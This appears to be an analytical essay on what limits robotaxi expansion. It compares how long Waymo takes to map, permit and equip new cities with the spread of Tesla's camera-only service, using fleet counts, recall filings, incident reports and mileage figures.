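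Announcements often don't distinguish between the last two columns. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could now hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo was admitting people gradually from its waiting lists. Waymo (2026) similarly said in July that anyone could download the app and hail a car in more than 10 cities. It was serving 11 cities at the time, and according to its later posts, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still invitation-only.

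The intervals have become much shorter.

| Cities | Driverless tests to first public riders | First public riders to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | about 3 years | – |
| Miami | 6 to 10 weeks | – |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | at most 14 weeks | 23, 25 and 33 weeks |
| Nashville | – | 8 to 12 weeks |
| San Diego, Tampa | at most 8 weeks | 6 weeks |

Phoenix is a poor baseline because Waymo was also learning how to run a driverless taxi service there. The change within 2026 is better evidence. Waymo took about a quarter as long to go from its first public riders to a full opening in Tampa as it did in Dallas, though the launches were only six months apart.

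The earlier part of the process is harder to time, partly because Waymo doesn't publish when it finishes a map. Los Angeles took about five years from the first mapping drives to paid rides, but Waymo wasn't working on a launch there that whole time. Recent cities have taken around a year or less. KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026) mentions "several months of testing" before the Texas openings.

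Waymo has also moved faster than some expected. InsideEVs' *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* (2025) projected that the company would reach at least 12 cities by the end of 2026 if its plans held. Waymo reached 14 by the start of September.

### Four cities in one day

On 24 February 2026, Waymo opened its service to the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes this as the company's first simultaneous opening in several cities. A year earlier, Waymo ran commercial services only around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* (Korosec, 2026).

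Each city needs its own map and local testing, so Waymo must have been able to prepare the four cities at the same time. A long preparation need not mean few openings, just as a construction company that takes nine months to build a house can build several at once.

The three Texas cities started driverless tests within weeks of each other and took their first riders on the same day. Waymo opened fully in Dallas 23 weeks later and in San Antonio 33 weeks later. The maps of the first service areas were already in use, so they cannot explain the ten-week difference. Waymo hasn't given a reason, but the number of cars is one possibility, since Houston started with only dozens. Particle.news' *Waymo Opens Driverless Rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando* (2026) put the first zones in the four cities at roughly 25 to 60 square miles.

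Waymo has been mapping cities long before launching in them since at least 2020. That year it wrote about lessons from mapping more than 25 American cities, and almost five years later it had commercial services in three areas. Some of the early maps probably covered only part of a city, and Waymo would have had to update them before using them. But if a lack of maps had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have opened more cities sooner.

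### San Diego's permit

Legal approval can take a long time. In California, Waymo needs it from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may charge passengers. For each new area, Waymo sends the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan.

| Area | Request | Approval | Days | Formal protests |
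|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 | 5 |
| More of the Peninsula, with San José | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | 0 |
| 18 counties, with San Diego and Sacramento | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 | 0 |

Opposition doesn't explain the longest wait for approval. The CPUC approved the Los Angeles request in six weeks, over protests from the city's transport department, two other local governments, San Francisco's county transport authority and a taxi drivers' group (CPUC, 2024). The San José request drew no protests and took slightly longer (CPUC, 2025). The San Diego request also drew no protests but took more than six months (CPUC, 2026).

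The third request was much bigger than the others. It covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as new territory. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) puts the territory at roughly 40,000 square miles, including freeways, rural roads and rail crossings. CPUC staff suspended the request until 27 June for further review. They later extended the suspension to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), but finished the review six weeks before that date.

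The DMV approved the wider area on 21 November 2025, almost nine months before the commission's approval. Waymo filed its request with the commission about two months after the DMV's decision. Earlier that November, Waymo (2025) had said that its software was "easily adapting" to San Diego and that the company was working on its permits. Waymo admitted the first public riders 18 days after the final approval.

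Tampa and Denver make it doubtful that San Diego was waiting only for a permit. They did not need California's permission, yet they opened at the same time as San Diego. All three cities also started driverless tests in the same few weeks of summer. Either Waymo timed San Diego's tests to fit the expected approval, or San Diego was no further ahead than the other two. Waymo had told CBS News (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*) that it expected riders there in mid-2026, so the permit probably delayed San Diego's opening by a couple of months at most.

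Sacramento received the same approval on the same day but was not among Waymo's 14 cities in September. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reported that the expansion would take time because the company had to set up depots, charging and other local infrastructure.

In Pennsylvania the law was a firmer barrier. Waymo sent about a dozen human-driven cars to Philadelphia in the summer of 2025, according to WHYY's *Self-driving car company Waymo officially expands to Philadelphia*. By early December the software was driving with specialists on board. The human-driven stage, including any mapping, had therefore taken no more than about six months, during which the company said it had no immediate plans for a taxi service. But PhillyVoice's *Waymo moves closer to rolling out its self-driving cars in Philly* (2025) reported that the state's permission for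 rides still required a driver in the car, a rule that would also have applied to a company without maps.

### 250 square miles in a week

Waymo has to map new streets whether it is launching in a city or extending its service area, but for an extension most of the other preparation is already done. The October 2026 expansion is therefore a good test of how much mapping slows Waymo down. On 27 October Waymo said it would add nearly 250 square miles across five cities over the next week, including Torrance in the Los Angeles area and La Jolla in San Diego, and would nearly double its eastern coverage in Orlando.

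Dallas's first service area was about 50 square miles, so Waymo added roughly five times that area. In August 2024, by contrast, the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins reported that San Francisco's service area was growing by 10 square miles, to 55. Electrek (2026) estimated that Waymo's spring 2026 expansions in five cities would increase its total service area from about 1,100 to 1,400 square miles.

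Mapping does not seem to be the slowest part of opening a city. If it were, 250 square miles of extensions should take about as long as five launches of 50 square miles each, but the extensions seem to take much less time. Waymo extended its San Diego service to La Jolla only eight weeks after admitting its first riders in the city. By then it already had a depot, staff, a permit and locally tested software there.

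The announcement doesn't include the date Waymo mapped the new streets, and the work may have started months earlier. If so, it didn't delay service in the areas that were already open. Mapping would have slowed the expansion only if Waymo had cars and permits ready and was waiting for the map, and nothing in the October expansion suggests that.

Las Vegas suggests a constraint other than mapping and software testing, since Waymo had the map and tested software there before it did in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that Waymo went driverless there in July, ahead of those three cities, but admitted public riders after them. On 21 October the service area was still only 24 square miles. Particle.news' *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit* (2025) noted that Nevada required separate clearances for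 testing and for commercial service, which may be part of the reason Las Vegas opened last.

### Why each city should be easier than the last

Waymo says the local peculiarities it has to deal with are "becoming fewer with every city". If a city presented 1,000 kinds of driving situation and the software already handled 95 per cent of them, engineers would have 50 left to work on. At 99 per cent, they would have 10. A small improvement in the general software can therefore shorten a launch a lot.

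Finding those last situations is a different job, and it doesn't shrink in the same way. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting a situation at least once,

test miles needed ≈ 3 × average miles between encounters

Suppose 50 test cars each drive 100 miles a day, or 5,000 miles in total. To have a 95% chance of encountering a peculiarity of the city that turns up once in 10,000 miles, they need about six days. For one that turns up once in 100,000 miles they need 60 days, and for one in a million miles, 600. These times are the same whether 10 peculiarities are left or 50, so as the number shrinks, testing time falls more slowly than engineering time.

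Situations that occur in many cities are easier to find because Waymo's whole fleet can encounter them. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it encounters a situation that occurs once every million miles about four times a week. If cars in Phoenix and Atlanta have already encountered a situation, a test team in Tampa doesn't have to find it again. The team still has to find situations specific to Tampa, and Waymo will discover the rarest of these only after it opens there.

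This may be why reports of trouble have continued. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for as they spread to more cities. That report and Waymo's statement can both be true. If surprises per mile halve while the fleet drives three times as far, the total number of surprises rises by half. Waymo has published no figures for how fast the peculiarities are decreasing, so outsiders have to judge by the shorter waits, which could also reflect practice at running launches or a greater willingness to open early.

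### Snow, left-hand traffic and foreign law

The savings are largest when the next city resembles the ones before it, and most of Waymo's cities so far have had mild winters. Denver is the company's main step into colder places. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo designed the sixth-generation system on the Ojai with snowier roads in mind. Snow hides lane markings, clings to sensors and lengthens braking distances, and a fleet in Miami gets no practice driving in it. Snow testing also has to wait for winter, so a company that isn't ready by spring may lose most of a year. Denver opened in September and had not yet had a winter with public riders when Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone in October. Snow may have been a reason for leaving Denver out of that opening, though Waymo didn't say so.

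Detroit is a better comparison. Waymo announced it together with San Diego and Las Vegas, and planned to open all three in 2026. eWeek's *Waymo Hits the Road in Three New Cities* (2025) reported that mapping and testing would soon begin in each, and Particle.news reported that mapping drives in Detroit began that same week. San Diego and Las Vegas had riders within a year, but Detroit was neither in the July group of driverless launches nor among the 14 cities in September. Detroit's streets are unlikely to be much harder to map. Its winters are harsher, and Michigan required a ride-hailing permit, so either is a more likely cause of the delay than mapping.

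Traffic drives on the left in London, Tokyo and Singapore, which are all on Waymo's list of new cities. Much of the software should carry over, because a cyclist looks the same on either side of the road. But the turn across oncoming traffic is a left turn in Phoenix and a right turn in London, and the software was trained to predict where other cars will go mostly on data from American roads. Engineers can mirror recordings to make up for some of the missing data, but they would still need local data on signs, junctions and driving habits.

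In October 2025, a month before the San Diego announcement, Waymo announced that it would start service in London the following year with the fleet operator Moove as its partner, according to Stocktwits' *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Services In San Diego, Las Vegas, Detroit*. In September 2026, San Diego was open, but Waymo was still writing of "initial deployment plans" for London and Munich. In Japan, Toyota's bZ4X will be tested and validated as a robotaxi before it goes to other major markets, according to *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi* (Furlong, 2026).

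Laws also differ by country. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and then had to work out the detailed rules. Germany has allowed driverless cars since 2021, but only in approved operating areas. Japan has allowed driverless services with a local permit since 2023. Area-by-area approval could slow both the launch in a city and later expansion there. Waymo also has to arrange services abroad that it already has at home, such as insurance and claims handling. In Europe, it has teamed up with Allianz Partners on both.

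Waymo plans to start mapping Toronto in October 2026 and carry its first riders there in 2028, 15 to 26 months later. San Diego took ten months from announcement to first riders. Traffic in Toronto drives on the right and the street grid is much like an American city's, so if mapping set the pace, Toronto should not need so much longer than San Diego. But Toronto also has cold winters, a legal system new to Waymo and no existing Waymo depot.

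### Does mapping take most of the time?

Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego 302 days after announcing the city. A first service area of 50 square miles is about a fifth the size of Chicago, so the assumptions used earlier for Chicago give 10 to 24 days of mapping drives and annotation, or 3 to 8 per cent of San Diego's wait. Even if mapping took three times as long, it would account for less than a quarter of the wait.

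Waymo's actual mapping time could be longer than this estimate if small teams map many cities at once, or if the company checks its maps more slowly than assumed. But the cases where the causes of delay can be separated also count against maps as the cause. San Antonio lagged behind Dallas when both were already mapped, Philadelphia had to wait for the law, and Las Vegas opened late despite going driverless early. The intervals that outsiders can date also fell steeply while Waymo kept using detailed maps.

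On these figures, a rival that needs no map would open each city a few weeks earlier than Waymo. It would not grow faster as a result, because the number of cities a company opens in a year depends on how many it can prepare at once. Mapping could limit that number if it occupied a large part of the fleet, but a dozen mapping cars in each of 20 cities would be 240 cars, about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 robotaxis that Alvarez reported Waymo had in the United States as of May 2026.

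## What limits the number of cars Waymo can run?

Waymo served 10 cities in February 2026 and 15 by October. Its fleet has grown more slowly, and the company's plans for 2027 require the fleet to grow several times faster than it has so far.

### Fleet size and growth

Waymo doesn't publish a running count of its cars, so outsiders rely on interviews, press reports and recalls. Recalls give the most exact numbers, because Waymo owns all the cars and has to tell NHTSA how many have a fault. CarScoops reported 3,067 cars in a recall of software that Waymo released before 5 November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 as of 20 April 2026. The newest count, 4,488, comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and appears to cover the whole fleet in November.

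Other counts are lower than the recall totals, which probably include cars that can drive themselves but don't yet carry passengers. Dolgov said about 3,000 in March. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced a Bloomberg breakdown by city that adds up to at least 3,800 on 1 September, and Dimauro gave 4,000 on 19 October.

How fast the fleet is growing depends on which counts one compares. If growth is steady,

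doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(cars at the end / cars at the start)

| Period | Cars | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2026, low count | 3,000 to 4,000 | 7 | 17 months |
| March to October 2026, high count | 3,000 to 4,500 | 7 | 12 months |
| Recall counts, November 2025 to November 2026 | 3,067 to 4,488 | 12.5 | 23 months |
| Recall counts, April to November 2026 | 3,791 to 4,488 | 7 | 29 months |
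| Reported plan, October 2026 to December 2027 | 4,000 to 20,000 | 14.4 | 6 months |

The recall counts show slower growth, and they are the better guide because Waymo compiles them the same way each time. One explanation for the difference is that Waymo spent part of 2026 putting cars it had already equipped into service, which it can't do indefinitely.

Dimauro's sources also gave a target of 8,000 cars for the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Waymo had not responded to a request for comment when that article appeared. Waymo had 4,488 cars on 19 November, so it would have to add about 585 a week until New Year to reach the target. Since April, it had added about 23 a week. It will almost certainly miss the target unless the 8,000 includes vans still waiting for their equipment. Reaching 20,000 by the end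 of 2027 would take about 270 a week, nearly 12 times the recent pace.

Rides are harder to count than cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put Waymo's rides at more than half a million a week in October, the same round number that The Next Web gave in May. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month is much higher, but it assumes that the San Francisco Bay Area provides 1.4 million. State data reported by Hubbard show 1.53 million rides for all of California in September, and more than 900 of the state's cars were in Los Angeles, so the 1.4 million was probably a statewide figure. California's cars averaged about 24 rides a day each. If Waymo's other cars were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 rides a week, but cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy.

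Waymo gave 50 per cent more rides in California in September than a year earlier. At that rate, rides would double in about 20 months, which is close to the doubling time from the recall counts. But September's rides were only 8 per cent above April's peak.

### Finding vehicles to equip

Waymo doesn't build cars, so its growth depends on other companies' production. Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE in December 2024 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), and Waymo has been drawing on a finite stock since then. It had at least 3,871 Jaguars on 19 May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways. Subtracting them from November's fleet of 4,488 leaves at most about 600 Ojais, unless Waymo has retired some Jaguars.

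Retirements will soon affect how fast the fleet can grow. Waymo equipped the oldest of these Jaguars in March 2022. If a car lasts a little over four years, a fleet of 3,900 needs about 900 replacements a year, or 17 a week, which is not far below the 23 cars a week by which the fleet has been growing.

Waymo needs the Ojai both to expand its fleet and to replace retired cars. Herger cites a New York Post report that Waymo planned to import a total of 5,100 of the vans from China by the end of 2026, more than eight times the number that seem to be running. Waymo has kept buying them despite a 127.5 per cent tariff, presumably the 100 per cent on Chinese electric vehicles plus other duties.

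The US ban on Chinese and Russian cars that contain connected or autonomous software is a bigger risk. Waymo's vans comply because they arrive without that software. If the government extended the ban to vehicles without it, Waymo would lose the only new model it has in service in significant numbers.

Hyundai could replace that supply, but it has yet to produce robotaxis for Waymo in volume. It has said it plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, according to Stumpf, and it already builds the model in Georgia, where the tariff on Chinese vehicles doesn't apply. But Herger wrote in October that few of the cars had appeared on the streets.

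Waymo fits its vehicles with sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. According to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle*, the company is working towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. That would be enough for the 2027 plan, which needs about 14,000 a year, or more if Waymo also has to replace retired vehicles. The plant is evidently not yet producing cars at anything like that rate. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in three cities only on 19 August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), and a new production line often starts slowly while workers fix early faults.

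Tesla would avoid most of these limits. It builds its own cars in the United States and installs the cameras and computer on the same assembly line, although the Cybercab faces federal rules written for cars with steering wheels. But Tesla's advantage comes mainly from being a carmaker. A camera-only company without a factory would have to find a supplier, as Waymo does, though it would have fewer parts to install. And if a carmaker installed lidar on its own assembly line, a fleet with lidar would no longer need a separate plant for adding sensors.

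### Riders, depots and charging

Twenty thousand cars also need passengers. The breakdown by city that Herger reproduced shows how thinly Waymo has spread its cars so far.

| Area, 1 September 2026 | Cars | Service area (square miles) | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | about 7.5 |
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 | about 3.6 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
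| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 | about 1.4 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 | about 0.8 |
| All 14 areas | at least 3,800 | about 1,590 | about 2.4 |

At the Los Angeles density, 20,000 cars would cover about 2,700 square miles, 1.7 times the September total. At the average density, they would cover more than 8,000. Waymo therefore has to make its service areas much larger or find many more riders in the existing ones. Larger areas take more mapping, but the October expansions suggest that Waymo can do this quickly where it already operates. Finding riders may be harder. The share of miles driven empty in California rose over the summer, and one of Hubbard's explanations is that Waymo added cars faster than it gained riders.

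A camera-only fleet needs riders too, but cheaper cars could let it attract more of them with lower fares, especially in smaller towns.

Each car also needs somewhere to park, charge and get cleaned. Stumpf says people at the depots still vacuum the cars and plug them in. A car that drives 190 miles a day and uses 0.45 kilowatt-hours a mile needs about 86 kilowatt-hours daily. A depot for 200 cars therefore uses about 17 megawatt-hours a day, and needs a supply of a little over 2 megawatts to do all its charging in eight hours overnight. Waymo would need 100 depots of that size for 20,000 cars, compared with 22 for its present fleet.

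These figures are assumptions that illustrate the work involved. Waymo has to find land close to its riders, because a distant depot adds miles driven without passengers, and it may have to wait for the electricity company to install a larger power connection. More engineers or better software would not shorten that wait much.

Robotaxis would still need depots without lidar. A lighter car with less equipment would use less electricity, and at 0.30 kilowatt-hours a mile, the same electrical connection could charge 50% more cars. If people owned the cars in a camera-only fleet, they could also charge and clean them at home. A company that ran its own camera-only taxis would need much the same land and staff as Waymo.

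### Remote assistance

When a Waymo meets a situation its software may not handle well, it can contact remote assistance staff, who answer questions and suggest a route while the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

Hubbard's California data suggest that this ratio provides ample staff. Staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, 3,000 cars driving 190 miles a day would stop for help about 2,800 times a day, or fewer than two times an hour for each person on duty. Staff may also help cars that keep moving, and the state's count may leave out those requests.

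Spare staff capacity is useful when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but some cars also asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. It then changed the software so that cars would cross more decisively during regional power cuts.

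If 300 cars send requests for help at the same moment and each takes two minutes to answer, 70 people need about nine minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark traffic light and sent new requests. Hiring more people helps, but reducing the number of requests helps more, especially during events that affect a whole city.

If the February ratio held, 20,000 cars would require about 470 people on duty at a time, or roughly 2,000 employees working in shifts. That is a modest staff for a fleet of that size, so staffing is unlikely to stop Waymo from running that many cars. However, stops per mile were the same in the third quarter as in the second, so the workload per mile isn't yet falling as the software improves.

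A driverless camera-only car would also need remote help. It might need more or less than a Waymo, depending on how often its software has low confidence, and no public figures allow a comparison. A safety monitor on board would handle the awkward cases instead, but at far greater cost per car.

### School buses, floods and police

Waymo's cars all run nearly the same software, so a fault found in one is usually present in thousands. Waymo can also correct them all within days, but a fix doesn't always work.

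School buses are the clearest example. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymos stopped, or began to, but then moved off before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo's explanation mentioned features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule meant for another situation was interfering with how the cars responded to school buses. The company updated the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

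Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

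Better sensors would not have helped much here, because the cars had generally noticed the bus. The same was true in a flood in April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. The map helped Waymo close roads to the whole fleet at once, but a company without HD maps could do the same with an ordinary street map and a list of forbidden roads.

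In November, Waymo filed a recall concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before filing. A camera-only car would also have to remember an officer it could no longer see.

### Freeways

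Problems on freeways have led to the most serious restrictions on Waymo's service. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said in its recall filing that the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

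Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. It began releasing new software on 16 June and, according to the filing, started returning to freeways on 25 June. Hubbard dates the return to the end of July, probably because access came back gradually. Weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 13 per cent below April's peak, before rising to 357,000 in September. A weak summer may account for some of the drop, but the timing of the drop and recovery fits the freeway pause well.

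The fix didn't last. Rivers reports eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November, when cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. None of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every other market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

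At the end of November Waymo still had no permanent fix, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's ban would stay until the company fixed the problems. The ban makes Waymo's cars less useful, though it doesn't reduce the number the company may own. Trips across a large metropolitan area take longer on ordinary streets, so each car completes fewer of them and riders have less reason to choose Waymo.

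In its explanation, Waymo didn't blame out-of-date maps, and a car without a map would have had no advance notice of planned closures. Camera-only software would also have to decide when a few cones matter more than keeping up with traffic.

The problem gets worse as a fleet grows. Waymo's roughly 4,400 cars entered closed lanes 11 times in about six weeks. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 20,000 would do so about 50 times. Regulators react to the number of incidents as well as the rate, so a company has to halve its rate each time its fleet doubles to keep the number level. On Waymo's plan, that means halving it every six months. A camera-only fleet that grew faster would have to reduce its rate faster too.

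## How fast have Tesla's camera-only robotaxis spread?

Tesla's driverless mileage has doubled about once a month since July 2026, after a first year in which the service hardly grew. This fits the argument that camera-only fleets will spread quickly once their software is good enough. But Tesla also had cheap cars and no HD maps to make during that first year, so those advantages weren't enough to make the service grow quickly.

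### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it charged a flat fee of $4.20 and ran 10 or 12 cars in a limited zone, with an employee in each passenger seat in case of trouble. A month later, Fortune reported that Tesla had logged no driverless miles, while Waymo had just passed 100 million.

Tesla also runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area under the Robotaxi name, but according to Electrek, Tesla employees drive the Model Ys, with the company's driver-assistance software, FSD, switched on some of the time.

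Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a monitor in the car in January 2026. Driverless rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. The list of cities grew much faster than the fleet. In *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, 刘 (2026) counted only about 20 driverless Teslas in early June, all in Austin. This suggests that few or no cars were running in Dallas and Houston, despite the launches there two months earlier. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas and Waymo had 577.

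*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles in total by 22 July. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about 16 hours, though Tesla's total rose quickly after that date.

| Date (2026) | Total driverless miles | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | – |
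| 3 September | 1 million | 14,000 |
| 30 September | about 2 million | 37,000 |
| 2 December | up to 10 million | up to 127,000 |

The two-seat Cybercab joined the Austin fleet on 3 September. By 11 October Tesla had more than 300 in service there and was preparing to send some to Dallas, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) reported that Texas had more than 1,000 Cybercabs on its register by early December. Tesla planned to start Cybercab rides on 10 December in Miami, where it already ran Model Ys.

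### When the monitors left

Published dates for the end of safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis range from January to September 2026, mainly because they refer to different events. In October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, Tesla said its Austin cars had driven 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, but those miles don't count as driving without monitors because the monitors were sitting in the passenger seat.

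In January 2026, Tesla began carrying members of the public with no employee in the car. At first it moved the monitors into a chase car, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Nobody on board had to drive, but an employee following a few car lengths back supervised the car much more closely than Waymo's remote assistance does. Very few cars gave these rides. On 20 August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driverless. By September, Tesla had taken monitors out of most of its cars outside the Bay Area.

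Dow adds that Tesla now allows occasional remote control of its cars. A Tesla employee can apparently take over the driving, whereas Waymo's remote staff only advise the software. It is not clear how many of Tesla's "unsupervised" miles include remote driving.

### What the 10 million miles include

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million "autonomous" miles, though in September it had used the word "unsupervised". Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the new total included supervised rides or testing. In China, 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) called the miles driverless, but that may only be a translation of "autonomous".

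Tesla's mileage counter allows a rough check. 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, reports that it rose by an average of about 80,600 miles (129,700 km) a day in mid-October and 230,400 miles (370,800 km) a day at the start of December. If daily mileage grew by a steady percentage, the cars drove about 7.5 million miles between 1 October and 2 December. Adding the 2 million driverless miles Tesla had reported by the end of September gives 9.5 million.

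A total that included every supervised ride should be larger than 10 million miles. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, reported 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, about 2 million of which must have been supervised. Adding those would bring the total to around 11.5 million. This suggests that most, and possibly all, of the 10 million miles were driverless. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the counter may include the Bay Area cars and growth may have come late in the period.

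### Why growth stalled, then sped up

Tesla had plenty of cars, but its software, or its confidence in that software, limited the fleet's growth. It built 457,387 Model 3s and Model Ys in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. At that rate, the 20 driverless cars it had in early June equalled about six minutes of production. 刘 reported that Musk was waiting for version 15 of FSD before expanding further, and linked the caution to the fleet's 17 known crashes in Austin. On the July earnings call, Tesla said that expansion depended mainly on reliability and that it expected demand to far exceed supply, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

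Tesla's fleet of very cheap camera-only cars stayed at roughly its starting size for a year, while Waymo added well over a thousand expensive cars. The low price of its cars did not help Tesla grow until it was willing to run them without staff on board.

Tesla's driverless mileage began accelerating before the Cybercab arrived. Between 22 July and 3 September, Tesla drove 620,000 driverless miles, presumably almost all in Model Ys. In *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, James (2026) attributes the acceleration to the removal of in-car monitors. Some of that growth came from recategorizing miles the cars were already driving, because a car's miles count as driverless only once its monitor is removed.

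Tesla's new Cybercabs took over in September. Tesla had started making them in April and now has the installed capacity to build more than 125,000 a year. About 1,000 are on the Texas register, so production is still far below capacity.

How much the software improved is harder to judge. Tesla had released version 14 to customers by October 2025, and in December 2026 IT之家 still expected Musk to announce progress on version 15 at the shareholder meeting. If the robotaxis were still on some form of version 14 in August, Tesla removed the monitors without the upgrade it had said it was waiting for. In that case, either smaller improvements were enough or Tesla became willing to accept more risk. Its mileage figures are consistent with either explanation.

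### Musk's forecasts

Musk promised in January 2025 that paid rides would start by June, and they did, with safety monitors. His later forecasts were less accurate. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* cites his July 2025 forecast that the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". Teslarati describes Tesla's plan for the first half of 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
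|---|---|---|
| 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025 | mid-2025 | 42 registered in all of Texas in June 2026 |
| Hundreds of thousands of cars, perhaps a million, in 2026 | June 2025 | about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area |
| No monitors in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | first rides in January 2026, most of the fleet by August |
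| 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | seven by July 2026, counting the Bay Area with its human drivers |
| Seven new cities in the first half of 2026 | early 2026 | Dallas and Houston by June, three Florida cities in July |

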